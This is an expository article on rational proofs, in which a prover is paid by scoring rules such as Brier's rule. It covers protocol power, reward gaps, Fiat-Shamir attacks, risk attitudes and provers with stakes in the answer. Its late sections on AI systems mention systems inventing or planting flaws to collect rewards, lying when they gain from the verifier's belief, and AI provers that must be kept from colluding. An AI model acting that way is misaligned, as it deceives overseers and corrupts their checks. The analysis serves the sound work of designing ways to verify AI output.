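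Counts can be nested more deeply, as in counts of counts of counts. The problems that need only a fixed number of levels make up the *counting hierarchy*. Azar and Micali prove that it contains exactly the yes-or-no problems that a rational Merlin-Arthur protocol can settle in a fixed number of rounds. They show that $k$ rounds are enough to settle every problem in level $k$, but none outside level $2k+1$.

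The upper limit exists because a machine could predict a rational prover's behaviour. For each possible last message, it could work out the average payment by counting over the verifier's coin tosses, then pick the message with the highest average. It could repeat this for each earlier message, back to the first. Each step back requires up to two more levels of counting.

Classical proofs with a fixed number of rounds gain nothing from rounds beyond a single question and reply, but rational proofs do gain from extra rounds, unless the counting hierarchy has only finitely many distinct levels.

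### Fewer rounds, but no more power in the end

If the number of rounds can grow with the size of the question, paying the prover no longer gives an advantage, because rational proofs then cover exactly PSPACE, the same class as classical interactive proofs.

A machine with polynomial memory can go through every possible exchange one at a time, find the messages that earn the prover the most, and so predict the answer a rational prover will give. Rational proofs therefore cover nothing outside PSPACE. They also cover everything in PSPACE, because the verifier can run a classical interactive proof of whichever answer the prover claims, and pay 1 if the proof succeeds and 0 if it fails.

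So paying the prover can reduce the number of rounds, but it doesn't let the verifier solve any problem that a classical verifier couldn't solve with more rounds. Most complexity theorists believe that some problems in PSPACE lie outside the counting hierarchy, and no fixed number of rounds is enough for those problems, whatever the verifier pays.

Saving those rounds also greatly weakens the prover's incentive to report the right count. Suppose the count is over 100 variables and the maximum payment is one dollar. If the verifier pays the dollar for a successful sum-check proof, a prover with a false count loses nearly all of it on average, because its proof almost never succeeds. If the verifier uses Brier's rule instead, a count that is off by one costs the prover $2^{-200}$ dollars. To raise that loss to one cent, the verifier would have to offer a maximum payment of about $10^{58}$ dollars.

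Larger errors cost the prover more. A report that is wrong by one percentage point loses one ten-thousandth of the maximum payment, which might well matter to a prover that answers many questions. So Brier's rule gives the prover a usable incentive to be roughly right, but almost no incentive to be exactly right. For a PP question, a rough answer is good enough unless the true share is very close to one half.

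### Verifiers that read only a few bits

Azar and Micali responded in 2013 with protocols for easier problems, in which the reward gap is much larger and the verifier does very little work. The basic case is a *threshold gate*, which outputs 1 if at least $t$ of its $n$ input bits are 1. The prover reports how many inputs are 1, then the verifier reads one input at random and pays the prover by Brier's rule. Campanelli and Datta note in *Fiat-Shamir Goes Rational* that a false report reduces the prover's expected reward by at least $2/n^2$.

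For circuits with several layers of threshold gates, the verifier works down from the output. The prover reports how many of the output gate's inputs are 1. The verifier then picks one of the gate's inputs at random and asks the same question about the gate that feeds it. It repeats this until it reaches the original data, where it reads a single bit. The payments for the upper layers are smaller, for the same reason as in the nested count.

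The verifier's running time grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, so doubling the input adds a small fixed amount of work. Unlike Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's verifier, it doesn't have time to read the whole input. Even squaring $q$ to compute the payment took slightly too long, so Azar replaced the squares with a random draw that has the same average.

Azar proves that verifiers this fast can settle exactly the problems that fixed-depth threshold circuits can solve, when the protocol uses short messages, a fixed number of rounds and a budget polynomial in the input's length. According to *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility Gap Guarantees*, these circuits can divide whole numbers and multiply long lists of them.

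A polynomial budget can still be large. For a single gate with 1,000 inputs, the verifier would need a maximum payment of a billion dollars to make every lie cost the prover at least $1,000 on average. Azar's bound on the budget grows as $n^{2d}$ for a circuit with $d$ layers. He also shows that, under standard assumptions, no protocol with a polynomial budget can cover #P, so replacing Brier's rule with another scoring rule would not fix the tiny reward gap in the original counting protocol.

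One round can settle harder problems if the prover may send a long message and the verifier reads only a few bits of it. One of Azar's protocols can determine whether any setting satisfies every clause of a formula. The prover sends the setting that satisfies the most clauses and reports how many it satisfies. The verifier picks a clause at random and pays $1,000 if the setting satisfies it. It then picks another clause and makes a much smaller payment by Brier's rule, treating the reported number as a forecast of whether the setting satisfies that clause. The first payment gives the prover a reason to find the best setting, and the second gives it a reason to report the count honestly. If the reported number is less than the total number of clauses, the verifier concludes that no setting satisfies them all. A classical verifier probably cannot reach that conclusion in any fixed number of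 rounds, even with far more time.

Other researchers assumed a less powerful prover. In *Rational Sumchecks*, Guo, Hubacek and colleagues (2015) describe their result from the previous year that a verifier can check the output of any circuit of logarithmic depth in one round, without reading the whole input, if the rational prover has limited computing power. They then extended the approach to every problem solvable in polynomial time. These protocols assume that the prover is rational and also, like classical arguments that rest on cryptography, that its computing power is limited.

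### Can the prover do without a live verifier?

Azar and Micali assumed that the verifier would follow the rules and pay the prover. Smart contracts, which are programs that run on a shared ledger and release money automatically, can now enforce this. But exchanging messages back and forth through a ledger is slow and awkward, so it would help if the prover only had to post a single message.

The Fiat-Shamir transform is a standard way to remove interaction from classical proofs. The prover runs everything written so far through a public hash function and uses the random-looking output in place of the verifier's next random message. In 2024 Campanelli and Datta applied the transform to two known rational protocols and found that both became insecure.

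Their first attack works because the verifier never reads the whole input. Suppose the task is to say whether all $n$ bits of the input are 1. A cheating prover starts with an all-ones input, writes an honest proof, and sees which bits the hash function selects for the verifier to read. It then changes one of the other bits to 0. The claim "all ones" is now false, but the verifier reads the same bits as before and pays the full reward.

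This attack fails if a fingerprint of the whole input goes into the hash function, but Campanelli and Datta tried that too and still found a way to cheat in the threshold protocol. If an input is half ones and half zeros, and a gate requires more than half ones, the true output is 0. The prover claims an output of 1, with a false count just large enough to support the claim, and computes which bit the verifier will read. About half the time that bit is a 1, and the payment is then higher than an honest answer would have earned. If the bit is a 0, the prover tries again with a gate that has a slightly higher threshold. It has $n/2$ gates to choose from, so it fails with probability at most $2^{-n/2}$.

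Both protocols are secure when a live verifier makes its random choices after the prover has committed itself. In a classical proof, a lie is accepted only if something very unlikely happens, so a prover that can retry thousands of times is still unlikely to succeed. In a rational proof, a liar often gets a high payment by chance, but lying pays less on average than honesty. That lower average no longer deters a prover that can see the payments in advance and discard the low ones. Campanelli and Datta suspect that the problem extends to other rational protocols of this kind, but they leave a general proof for future work.

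## What must be true of a prover's utility for payment to keep it honest?

Azar and Micali proved that reporting the true count earns the highest average payment under Brier's rule. But the verifier gets a true answer only if the prover also acts on even the smallest differences in pay, has no computing costs, cares only about the average payment, wants to be paid and expects to be. Any of these assumptions can fail while the others hold, and some failures do much more damage than others.

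### Provers that ignore small losses

With $n$ variables, reporting a count that is off by one lowers the prover's expected payment by $2/4^n$, where the maximum payment is 2. For 20 variables, the loss is about 1.8 trillionths. The definition of a rational proof assumes that this loss is enough to make the prover find and report the exact count.

A prover that ignores any loss below one millionth of the maximum payment may report a count that is off by about 1,000 out of a million. The verifier would have to offer a maximum payment of about $11 billion to make an off-by-one error cost the prover one cent.

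The alternative is to use only protocols with larger reward gaps. *Efficient Rational Proofs for Space Bounded Computations* (Campanelli and Gennaro, 2017) recounts that Azar and Micali's second paper and the 2014 work of Guo and colleagues both required a "noticeable" gap, meaning at least one divided by a fixed power of the input's length. The protocols for threshold circuits meet this standard, but the original counting protocol does not. Azar's result on budgets implies that, under standard assumptions, no other one-round protocol for #P can meet it either. A many-round protocol with a single prover can meet it easily, because the verifier can pay for a successful sum-check proof. However, the gap is defined for provers that always answer wrongly, so even a noticeable gap protects the verifier less against occasional lies. A prover that lies a tenth of the time may lose only a tenth of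 the gap.

A stricter verifier might require every lie to cost the prover a fixed share of the payment, however long the input. This is easy for a single question in NP, such as whether any setting of the variables makes the formula "$x_1$ or ($x_2$ and $x_3$)" true. The verifier pays 1/2 for "no". For "yes", the prover must supply a setting, and it earns 1 if the setting works and 0 if it fails. Here, answering "yes" with $x_1$ true and the other two variables false earns 1, while "no" earns 1/2. If no setting worked, "no" would earn 1/2 and every "yes" would earn 0. In both cases a lie costs the prover half of the maximum payment.

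The verifier can ask several such questions at once and pay the average, but then a lie about one of ten questions costs the prover only a twentieth of the maximum payment. *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility Gap Guarantees* proves that no design does substantially better, at least when the prover sends one message and the verifier uses very little memory and few coin tosses.

The proof shows how to solve the problem without the prover. It assumes that every wrong answer costs the prover more than a tenth of the maximum payment. It divides the range of possible average payments into 20 strips of equal width and uses two questions about each strip: does any message earn an average payment in it, and does any such message give the answer "yes"? Both are NP questions, because the message itself serves as the certificate and the verifier makes few enough coin tosses to check every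 outcome. All the messages in the highest occupied strip must give the same answer, since a wrong one would fall more than a tenth of the maximum payment below the best, and so into a lower strip. The answers to these 40 NP questions therefore settle the original problem.

A larger gap therefore makes such a one-message protocol less powerful, because the number of NP questions it can replace is only inversely proportional to the gap. The protocol can still handle many optimisation problems, including some about the largest group of people who all know each other. It probably cannot handle counting, since by Toda's theorem the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse.

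More rounds can restore the lost power, and more provers can add to it. In *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (2015), several provers share one payment and may agree on a strategy beforehand, but cannot communicate once the questions start. Under standard complexity assumptions, these protocols settle more problems than single-prover rational proofs or classical proofs with several provers, even if every wrong answer must cost a fixed share of the payment. Two copies of one AI system could serve as the provers, but someone would have to make sure that they could not exchange messages during the questioning.

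### Provers that pay for their own computing

Finding the count takes work, but under Brier's rule a prover loses little by skipping it. A prover that always reports one half is paid exactly 1.5, whatever the formula and whichever setting the verifier tests, because one half is equally far from both possible outcomes. On the small formula, reporting the true fraction earns 1.53125 on average, so the prover can get about 98% of that payment without counting.

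If a formula is true in a share $p$ of its settings, a prover that knows $p$ earns $2(p-\tfrac12)^2$ more on average than one that guesses one half. This gain is 1/32 for the small formula, but only 0.0002 for a formula that is true in 51% of its settings. In the second case, the prover will skip the work if it costs more than 0.0002.

The usual remedy is to multiply every payment by the cost of the honest computation divided by the reward gap. Campanelli and Gennaro give this as a further reason to require a noticeable gap, which keeps the multiplier affordable. If working out the count for the small formula costs the prover $1, the multiplier is 32. An honest prover then earns $49 on average and keeps $48 after its costs, the same as a prover that guesses one half, so any multiplier above 32 makes honesty the better choice. With 20 variables and the same cost of $1, the maximum payment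 would have to be about $1.1 trillion.

A prover that wants to save computation can also do better than a blind guess by testing 1,000 random settings and reporting the share that worked. Sampling error then lowers its average payment by at most $2p(1-p)/1000$, which is never more than 0.0005. With 20 variables, it does about a thousandth of the work of trying every setting and still receives more than 99.9% of an honest prover's payment.

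But the verifier could have tested 1,000 random settings itself. So when payments are of ordinary size, a prover that has to pay for computing may sell the verifier an estimate that the verifier could have made at little more expense. The counting protocol's great advantage was that it gives the verifier a number it could not find alone, and that depends heavily on the assumption that computing is free.

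### Many bad answers instead of one good one

Multiplying the payments does not help when the verifier has a long queue of questions. Campanelli and Gennaro (2015), in *Sequentially Composable Rational Proofs*, considered a prover that can do a limited amount of computing and is offered more questions than it can answer properly. Volunteer computing projects, in which people donate computer time and collect points for completed tasks, work like this.

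Suppose the prover needs eight units of time to count honestly for a formula like the small one, and one unit to send a guess. In eight units it can earn 1.53125 by answering one question honestly, or 12 by reporting one half on eight different questions. A larger multiplier raises both totals by the same factor. On average, even a prover that picks each count at random earns more than half the maximum per answer, so two random answers earn more than one honest answer.

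Campanelli and Gennaro therefore proposed a stricter definition. If a batch of cheap answers costs no more to produce than one honest answer, then the batch must not earn noticeably more than that honest answer. It is enough that, for each question,

$$\frac{\text{prover's average reward}}{\text{honest reward}} \;\le\; \frac{\text{prover's cost}}{\text{honest cost}} + \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small allowance for luck. A prover that does a tenth of the work should get about a tenth of the pay. The guess of one half violates this badly, since it gets 98% of the pay for almost none of the work.

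They also designed a counting protocol that comes much closer to meeting the condition. Suppose we list the small formula's eight settings in order from 000 to 111. The formula is false for the first three and true for the other five. If we group the settings in consecutive pairs, the pairs contain 0, 1, 2 and 2 settings that make it true. The two halves of the list contain 1 and 4, for a total of 5.

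1. The prover states the total and the number in each half. The verifier checks that these add up.
2. The verifier picks a half at random, and the prover states the number in each of its two pairs. The verifier checks the addition again.
3. The verifier picks one of those pairs at random and tests both settings itself.
4. The verifier pays a fixed amount if everything agreed, and nothing otherwise.

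A prover that gives a false total must give a false number for at least one of the two halves, and then for at least one pair within that half. The verifier finds the false pair with probability at least 1/4. In expectation, a false count therefore costs the prover at least a quarter of the payment, whereas the smallest lie under Brier's rule costs it 1/64 of the maximum.

To pay in proportion to work, the protocol needs two more assumptions. One is that the prover cannot easily guess the intermediate results. The small formula violates this, because a prover that claims all eight settings work will be right about two of the four pairs and get paid half of the time. In a long computation, each intermediate state may be thousands of bits long, so guessing is much less of a concern. The prover might still recognise a question it has already answered, so the guarantee covers only questions drawn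 at random from some suitable source.

The other assumption is that the prover does its work before the verifier starts choosing. Otherwise the prover can put off testing and claim at every level that half of the settings work. Once only two pairs are left, it tests one pair, truthfully reports how many of its settings work, and puts the whole error into the other pair. The verifier then pays it at least half of the time. With 20 variables, the prover only has to test two settings out of about a million.

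Campanelli and Gennaro suggest two ways to prevent this. The verifier can demand instant replies, but ordinary network delays are likely to be longer than the time a cheating prover needs. Or the prover can commit to all of its intermediate results at the start by publishing a short cryptographic fingerprint of them, and then reveal only the ones the verifier asks for. This works only if the prover cannot break the cryptography, so it again assumes a limit on the prover's computing power, as cryptographic arguments do.

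Their 2017 paper extends the method from counting to any computation that finishes in a reasonable time, and the verifier's work is small if the computation needs little memory. The prover reports the machine's final state and then its state halfway through. The verifier picks one half at random, and they repeat the process on that half until only a single step is left to check. A run of a million steps takes about 20 rounds, and the verifier catches a false result with a probability of at least about one in a million. That probability is far too low for a classical proof, but it can be enough when the prover loses its payment for failing a check.

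Every protocol known in 2017 to satisfy the stricter definition relied on spot checks like these. Campanelli and Gennaro did not know whether a scoring rule could satisfy that definition too.

### Provers that care about risk

Brier's rule makes the truth pay best on average, but the payment for any one answer depends on chance. On the small formula, an honest prover receives either 1.71875 or 1.21875, while a prover that says 4 always receives 1.5. A prover that dislikes risk may therefore prefer to say 4, even though the average payment is slightly lower.

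To see how far this can move the answer, add seven variables that the formula ignores. There are then 1,024 settings, of which 640 work. Suppose the prover's utility is the square root of the payment, so that each extra unit of money matters less than the one before. It chooses its reported share $q$ to maximise

$$\tfrac{5}{8}\sqrt{2-2(1-q)^2} \;+\; \tfrac{3}{8}\sqrt{2-2q^2}.$$

The maximum is at about $q = 0.5945$, so the prover reports 609 instead of 640. A prover that likes risk errs in the other direction, reporting 896 if its utility is the square of the payment.

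Both provers still correctly report that more than half of the settings work, as would any prover that weighs outcomes by their probability and prefers a larger payment to a smaller one. A report of $q$ below one half offers the same two possible payments as a report of $1-q$, but $1-q$ earns the larger payment when the setting works, which is the likelier outcome here. The prover therefore always does better by reporting $1-q$ than $q$. Its attitude to risk can make the exact count wrong without changing its answer to a single PP question.

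The verifier can also remove the effect of the prover's risk attitude by offering one fixed prize and using the score to set the chance of winning it. For the small formula, the verifier tosses six coins to pick a number from 1 to 64. If the prover reported 5, it wins on numbers up to 55 when the tested setting works and up to 39 when the setting fails. Its overall chance of winning is 49/64, compared with 48/64 if it had reported 4 or 6.

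The only two outcomes are now prize or no prize, so the curvature of the prover's utility no longer matters. Anyone who wants the prize prefers a higher chance of winning it. The prover with square-root utility would report 640 out of 1,024 under this scheme.

*Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility Gap Guarantees* uses the same conversion for a different purpose, to compare rational proofs with classical ones. It shows that any payment rule can become a prize lottery at the cost of a few extra coin tosses and some loss of reward gap from rounding. (No rounding is necessary for Brier's rule if the verifier tosses two coins per variable.)

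Winning the lottery's prize does not show that the prover told the truth, even though the lottery has only two outcomes, like a classical verifier that accepts or rejects. An honest prover wins 75% of the time on a formula that is true in half of its settings. If a formula is never true and the prover claims that it is true in one setting in eight, the prover wins with probability 63/64. The payment rule guarantees only that telling the truth about that same formula would have given the prover a higher chance of winning. The lottery becomes a classical proof if a clear gap separates the best average payments for all questions with the answer "yes" from those for all questions with the answer "no".

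A lottery doesn't solve the problems of small losses or computing effort. In the small example, honesty raises the prover's chance of winning by only 1/64, and a prover that finds this too small to bother with will behave as it would without the lottery. The lottery also depends on the prover treating a 49/64 chance as exactly 49/64. A prover that misjudges or rounds probabilities may still give a wrong count.

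### Verifiers that may not pay

A prover responds to the payment it expects, and that expectation depends on whether it trusts the verifier. Campanelli and Datta point out that a dishonest verifier could bias its coin tosses or abandon the protocol.

Biased coins are enough to remove all incentive to report honestly. After a report of 5, a verifier that wants to save money can choose a setting that fails and pay 1.21875. After a report of 3, it can choose one that works and pay the same. Only a report of 4 is safe, because it earns 1.5 either way. So a prover that expects this will report that half the settings work, whatever the formula, provided that the verifier can find settings of both kinds. The verifier then doesn't even learn whether more than half of them work.

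A risk of not being paid can be less harmful. If the prover expects to go unpaid a fifth of the time whatever it answers, every average payment falls by a fifth and the truth still earns the most, though by a smaller margin. But a false report can earn more if nonpayment depends on the result. Suppose the prover expects the verifier to refuse any payment above 1.6. An honest report of 5 then pays nothing whenever the tested setting works, so its average payment falls to about 0.46, while a report of 4 still averages 1.5.

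A smart contract can guarantee the payment, but it must also keep the verifier from choosing a convenient setting. Both sides can therefore contribute to the random choice. The verifier first publishes a commitment to a random number, and the prover then sends its count with a random number of its own. After the verifier reveals its number, the contract combines the two random numbers to select the setting. This keeps the prover from predicting the setting and the verifier from steering it. If the verifier refuses to reveal its number, the contract can pay the prover the maximum.

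*Rational Proofs against Rational Verifiers* (Inasawa and Yasunaga, 2017) builds the problem into its definition by letting the verifier depart from the protocol whenever this lowers the prover's reward. It constructs a three-message scheme for delegating computations to a prover in this setting. The scheme handles a much narrower range of computations than the protocols for honest verifiers. Campanelli and Datta (2024) noted that it applies only to specific threshold circuits, and they knew of no other work on rational verifiers.

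Verifiers may also be lazy. *It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) analyses this problem, known in blockchain work as the Verifier's Dilemma. If the prover never cheats, every check ends in "success". A verifier could then report "success" without checking, collect the same reward and save the cost of the check. A rational verifier would therefore stop checking, and the prover could start to cheat. The paper proves that no payment scheme can keep both parties honest all the time if checking costs anything, honest proofs always pass and the verifier reports only success or failure. The parties can instead settle into a mixture in which provers sometimes cheat and verifiers sometimes check.

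One repair is to plant known errors among the proofs and reward verifiers for finding them. This gives verifiers a reason to check even when no prover is cheating, as long as the expected reward covers the cost of checking. Zhao and colleagues combine planted items with payments that compare several verifiers' reports, for cases where nobody knows which report is right. Each verifier then does best by checking honestly, but only if the other verifiers are also honest.

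This dilemma is a minor problem for Brier's rule, because the verifier tests only one setting. It matters far more when a check takes an expert several hours, as checking an AI system's work often would.

### What counts as payment for an AI system?

The theorems assume that the prover maximises its average payment, but the payment need not be money. For an AI system, it might be a score used to adjust the network during training, a score used to choose among the system's outputs, or something people promise to a system already in use.

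In training, the score only determines how an algorithm changes the network. Nobody pays the system, so training doesn't depend on it trusting a promise of payment, but the people running the training do have to compute the score correctly. Whether the trained system then maximises that score is an empirical question.

Choosing the output with the highest score can select a wrong answer, even though it looks safer because people make the choice and the system's own goals seem not to matter. Suppose they collect many candidate answers, test one random setting of the small formula, score every answer by Brier's rule and keep the one with the highest score. If the setting works, the winner is 8, because the most confident forecast gets the full payment. If the setting fails, the winner is 0, so the right answer, 5, never wins.

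They could average the scores over many tests, but the true answer scores only slightly better, so random variation hides the difference until they have run a lot of them. Separating 5 from 4 with reasonable confidence takes a couple of hundred random tests, even though the formula has only eight settings. With 20 variables, separating the true count from one that is off by one takes on the order of a trillion tests, while counting directly takes about a million.

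The rational-proof theorems avoid this difficulty because their prover can already work out the answer, so it knows which report has the highest average payment. The payment gives the prover a reason to reveal what it knows. But payments are a very poor guide for a system, or a selection procedure, that has to discover the exact count from them alone.

A deal with a deployed system is closer to Arthur's arrangement with Merlin. People might offer the system something it wants, such as computing time or money for a cause it favours, in return for correct answers or for pointing out flaws in its earlier work. This could appeal to a system whose learned objective differs from the score it was trained on, because people can offer something that serves the learned objective. But they would first have to know what the system wants, and its own account may be unreliable.

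The system would also have to believe the offer. Its developers control what it sees and remembers, and they may test it with invented scenarios, so a genuine offer could look exactly like a test. It has no obvious way to enforce a promise, especially if payment is due after a newer model has replaced it. If it thinks it has a one-in-twenty chance of being paid, the promise has one twentieth of its intended effect. Developers could raise that estimate by publicly keeping their promises and placing the payment with an independent party, but the system would still learn about these arrangements through channels the developers control.

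A system that is paid for each flaw it discloses may invent flaws, or insert real ones to report later. Paying immediately in money or computing time also gives resources to a system that people do not trust. Delaying the payment reduces that danger, but makes it harder for the system to believe it will be paid.

Deals look most promising when people can check what they are buying. A verifier could pay only for answers that come with a classical proof, as Arthur did at first. If the system doesn't want the payment or doesn't believe it will come, it may stay silent or send a proof that fails, but it can get a false claim accepted only with the small probability that soundness allows. The verifier therefore relies on the payment only to get the system to cooperate. With Brier's rule, the verifier also relies on the payment to make the answer truthful, and a system that gains something else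 from the verifier's belief may forgo the money and lie.

### Assumptions, failures and repairs

| Assumption about the prover | What can happen without it | Repair, and what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| It acts on any difference in pay, however small | With 20 variables, a prover that ignores losses below a millionth of the maximum may be off by about 1,000 | Larger payments, or a protocol with a larger reward gap, which settles fewer problems unless it uses more rounds or several isolated provers |
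| Computing costs it nothing | A guess of one half earns 98% of the honest pay on the small formula | Multiply payments by the cost of the work divided by the reward gap, if the budget allows |
| It cannot gain by answering more questions badly | Eight guesses earn 12 in the time that one honest answer earns 1.53 | Spot checks that pay in proportion to work, with intermediate results that are hard to guess and fixed in advance |
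| It cares only about the average payment | A prover with square-root utility reports 609 instead of 640, though it gets the majority question right | A lottery for one fixed prize, if the prover judges probabilities correctly |
| It expects fair tests and full payment | A prover that expects biased tests reports one half for every formula | Money held by a third party or smart contract, and a random choice that both sides contribute to |
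| It expects the verifier to do the checking | A lazy verifier approves everything, and cheating becomes safe | Planted errors, with rewards large enough to cover the cost of checking |
| It wants the payment more than anything a lie could bring | The payment rule has no hold on its answer | Pay only for answers with a classical proof, where such a proof is feasible |

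## What happens if the prover has an interest in the answer itself?

A prover that wants its payment may also care what the verifier ends up believing. An AI system might earn points for an accurate estimate of how often a piece of code fails, for example, and also want people to adopt the code. The simplest model adds the two interests together. If the verifier pays $\lambda R(x,y)$ for the answer $y$, and the prover gains $s(y)$ when the verifier believes $y$, then the prover's utility is

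$$U(y) = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] + s(y).$$

Here $s$ is the *outside stake* and $\lambda$ is a scale factor that the verifier chooses. The prover does best by telling the truth if, for every wrong answer $y$,

$$\lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[R(x,f(x))] - \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]\big) \;>\; s(y) - s(f(x)).$$

The difference in brackets is at least the reward gap $\Delta$, so the prover is honest if $\lambda\Delta$ exceeds the most it could gain from a false belief.

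The formula "$x_1$ or ($x_2$ and $x_3$)" is true in five of its eight settings. Suppose the prover gains something if the verifier concludes that no more than half of the settings work. The lie that loses it the least expected payment is to report 4. Under Brier's rule with a maximum payment of 2, this lie earns 1.5 on average instead of 1.53125, so the prover does better by lying if it gains more than 1/32 (about three cents if the payments are in dollars) from the wrong conclusion.

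The prover needs a larger stake to gain from flipping the answer when the formula is more lopsided. If a share $p$ of the settings make the formula true and $p$ is above one half, the prover can flip the answer with the smallest loss by reporting exactly one half, which lowers its expected payment by $2(p-\tfrac12)^2$. That loss is 0.02 for a formula that is true in 60% of its settings. It is largest for a formula that is always true, at 0.5, or a quarter of the maximum payment. A stake worth slightly more than a quarter of the maximum payment can therefore overturn the majority answer for any formula.

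The problem is far worse when changing the count by one flips the answer. With 20 variables there are 1,048,576 settings. If 524,289 of them work, one more than half, the prover can flip the answer by understating the count by one, which lowers its reward by only about 1.8 trillionths. To outweigh a stake of 1, the verifier would have to multiply its rewards by about 550 billion. It doesn't know in advance how close the count is, so it must either offer rewards that large or accept that close questions may get false answers.

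### Stakes the verifier knows

If the verifier knows the prover's stake in the answer, it can cancel that stake. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the town park, or rent a banquet hall if the chance of rain is too high. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a kickback. If the true chance of rain is just below the mayor's threshold, the forecaster gains by exaggerating it.

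The remedy is to deduct the forecaster's benefit from its pay:

$$\text{payment} = \text{proper score} - \text{expert's benefit from the decision}.$$

The benefit and the deduction cancel, which leaves the expert with an ordinary proper scoring rule. Boutilier proves that all payment rules that make honesty optimal have this form. The mayor doesn't have to reveal her threshold beforehand, as long as she promises to deduct the benefit of whichever decision she takes.

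For the small formula, suppose the prover gains 0.5 if the verifier concludes that no more than half of the settings work, and the verifier deducts 0.5 from the payment whenever it reaches that conclusion. Reporting 4 then brings an average payment of 1 after the deduction, plus the gain of 0.5. The total of 1.5 is again less than the 1.53125 for reporting 5.

An expert that faces deductions may refuse to take part. To guarantee that it takes part, whatever it expects to happen if it refuses, the verifier must pay it enough to leave it at least as well off as its favourite decision would. The verifier could pay a bonus of 0.5 for the conclusion the expert dislikes instead of deducting 0.5 for the one it prefers, but such bonuses may have to be as large as the expert's largest stake. Boutilier therefore recommends experts whose interests match the decision maker's, whose stakes are small,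 or who cannot refuse to give a forecast.

Often the verifier will know the stake only roughly. Suppose it knows each benefit to within $\delta$. If it consistently deducts the lowest possible value, the expert can gain at most $\delta$ by misreporting. If it overestimates some benefits and underestimates others, the expert can gain up to $2\delta$. Under Brier's rule a misreport of $q$ instead of $p$ costs $2(q-p)^2$, so Boutilier's bounds become

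$$|q-p| \le \sqrt{\delta/2} \quad\text{or}\quad |q-p| \le \sqrt{\delta}.$$

With consistent deductions and $\delta = 0.02$, the report can be off by 10 percentage points. To bring that down to one point, the verifier must know the stake a hundred times more precisely. (Boutilier also states bounds proportional to $\delta$ itself, but they require a convex function with a kink of at least a fixed size at every possible forecast, and no such function exists.)

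So the verifier's uncertainty about the stake matters more than the stake's size. On the small formula, a stake of 0.5 that the verifier knows to within 0.01 does no harm, because 0.01 is less than 1/32, but a stake of 0.04 that the verifier doesn't suspect flips the answer.

The mayor is also better protected from small misreports than a verifier of exact claims. A small misreport changes her decision only when the chance of rain is close to her threshold, where the park and the hall are about equally good choices. Boutilier uses this to limit her loss, and suggests concentrating the penalties for misreporting around such thresholds. But if someone needs to know whether a count is more than half the total, the answer could be no for 524,288 and yes for 524,289, and the wrong answer may be useless.

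### Stakes the verifier does not know

Suppose the prover would like the verifier to believe that as many settings work as possible, and gains $kq$ when the verifier believes the share is $q$. It then maximises $kq - 2(q-p)^2$ plus a constant, and the best report is

$$q = p + \frac{k}{4}.$$

With $k = 0.5$, a prover that knows the true count is 5 reports 6. A prover with no stake would also report 6 if the count were 6, and a prover with $k = 1$ would report 6 if it were 4. The verifier sees only the report, so it cannot separate the prover's knowledge of the count from the effect of its stake.

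Statisticians faced a related problem when they paid experts to estimate probabilities. Bruno de Finetti had argued that the curvature of the expert's utility stops mattering if the payments are small enough. Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, found that small payments are enough only if the expert's fortune, apart from those payments, is independent of the event in question.

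For example, a shopkeeper will have \$1,600 if it rains on Saturday and \$12,100 if it stays dry. She thinks the two equally likely, and her utility is the square root of her wealth. A prize of \$4,800 would raise her utility from 40 to 80 if it rains, but only from 110 to 130 if it stays dry, so it is worth twice as much to her if it rains. If a lottery for the prize uses Brier's rule to set her chance of winning, she does best by reporting a two-thirds chance of rain, although she believes the chance is one half. Someone who didn't know her finances would assume she believed the chance was two-thirds.

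Kadane and Winkler's companion paper, reprinted as *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999), compares lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes as ways to elicit an expert's probabilities. All three elicit honest reports if the expert's utility is linear in money, even when the expert has a stake in the event. The lottery also elicits honest reports when utility is nonlinear, provided the expert has no stake. If the expert has both nonlinear utility and a stake, all three can produce distorted reports.

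The shopkeeper has a stake in the weather, which her report cannot change. A stake in the verifier's conclusion is more troublesome because the prover's report can influence that conclusion, and such a stake distorts the answer even when the prover's utility is linear. The counting protocol mostly avoids the shopkeeper's problem because it scores the prover on a randomly chosen setting, and the prover has little reason to care which setting is chosen. An AI system rewarded for forecasting events in the world could face both problems.

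### How checking weakens a stake

With Brier's rule, the verifier believes whatever count it receives, so a liar always gets what it wanted from the lie. If the verifier checks the answer and believes it only when the check succeeds, a liar gains nothing when it fails. Suppose the verifier pays $\lambda$ for a successful check, a lie passes with probability $\epsilon$, and the prover gains $s$ if the verifier believes the lie. An honest prover gets $\lambda$, and a liar gets $\epsilon(\lambda + s)$ on average. Lying pays only if

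$$s > \lambda\,\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}.$$

By this calculation, the protocols from earlier sections differ enormously on the small formula. Each has a maximum payment of 2 here.

| Protocol | Chance that the verifier believes a lie | Stake below which honesty pays best |
|---|---|---|
| Brier's rule | 1 | 1/32 |
| Spot check of one pair of settings | at most 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Sum-check, run once | at most 3/101 | about 65 |
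| Sum-check, run five times | less than 1 in 40 million | more than 80 million |

When the prover's stake in the answer is too large, the verifier believes a false answer every time under Brier's rule, but at most 3% of the time with one run of sum-check.

### Guarantees for every possible prover

Any payment rule that keeps a prover honest regardless of what the prover wants is also a classical proof. This is an inference from the definitions, not a theorem from a paper.

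Suppose a protocol guarantees that the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most $\epsilon$, whatever the prover's utility. This is equivalent to classical soundness, which limits every cheating strategy's chance of success to $\epsilon$. The guarantee has to cover a prover whose utility is 1 if the verifier accepts a false claim and 0 otherwise. Payments don't affect this prover, so it picks the strategy most likely to get a false claim accepted. That strategy succeeds with probability at most $\epsilon$, so every other strategy does too. Conversely, a bound on every strategy covers whichever one a prover's utility leads it to choose.

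A verifier that assumes nothing about the prover's utility gains no advantage from paying for truth. It can't use Brier's rule to get the exact count in one message, because a prover that values only false belief can send any wrong number and the verifier will believe it. Rational proofs can use fewer rounds than any classical proof only when they assume that such provers don't exist, or that the verifier can pay them enough to outweigh what they gain from deceiving it.

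Completeness already depends on a willing prover, and it cannot be extended to every prover. A prover that gets a utility of 1 only if the verifier does not accept a true claim can stay silent. Completeness for this prover would require the verifier to accept true claims even when the prover is silent, and soundness would require it to reject false ones. The verifier could then decide any claim by simulating a silent prover, so it would not need a real one.

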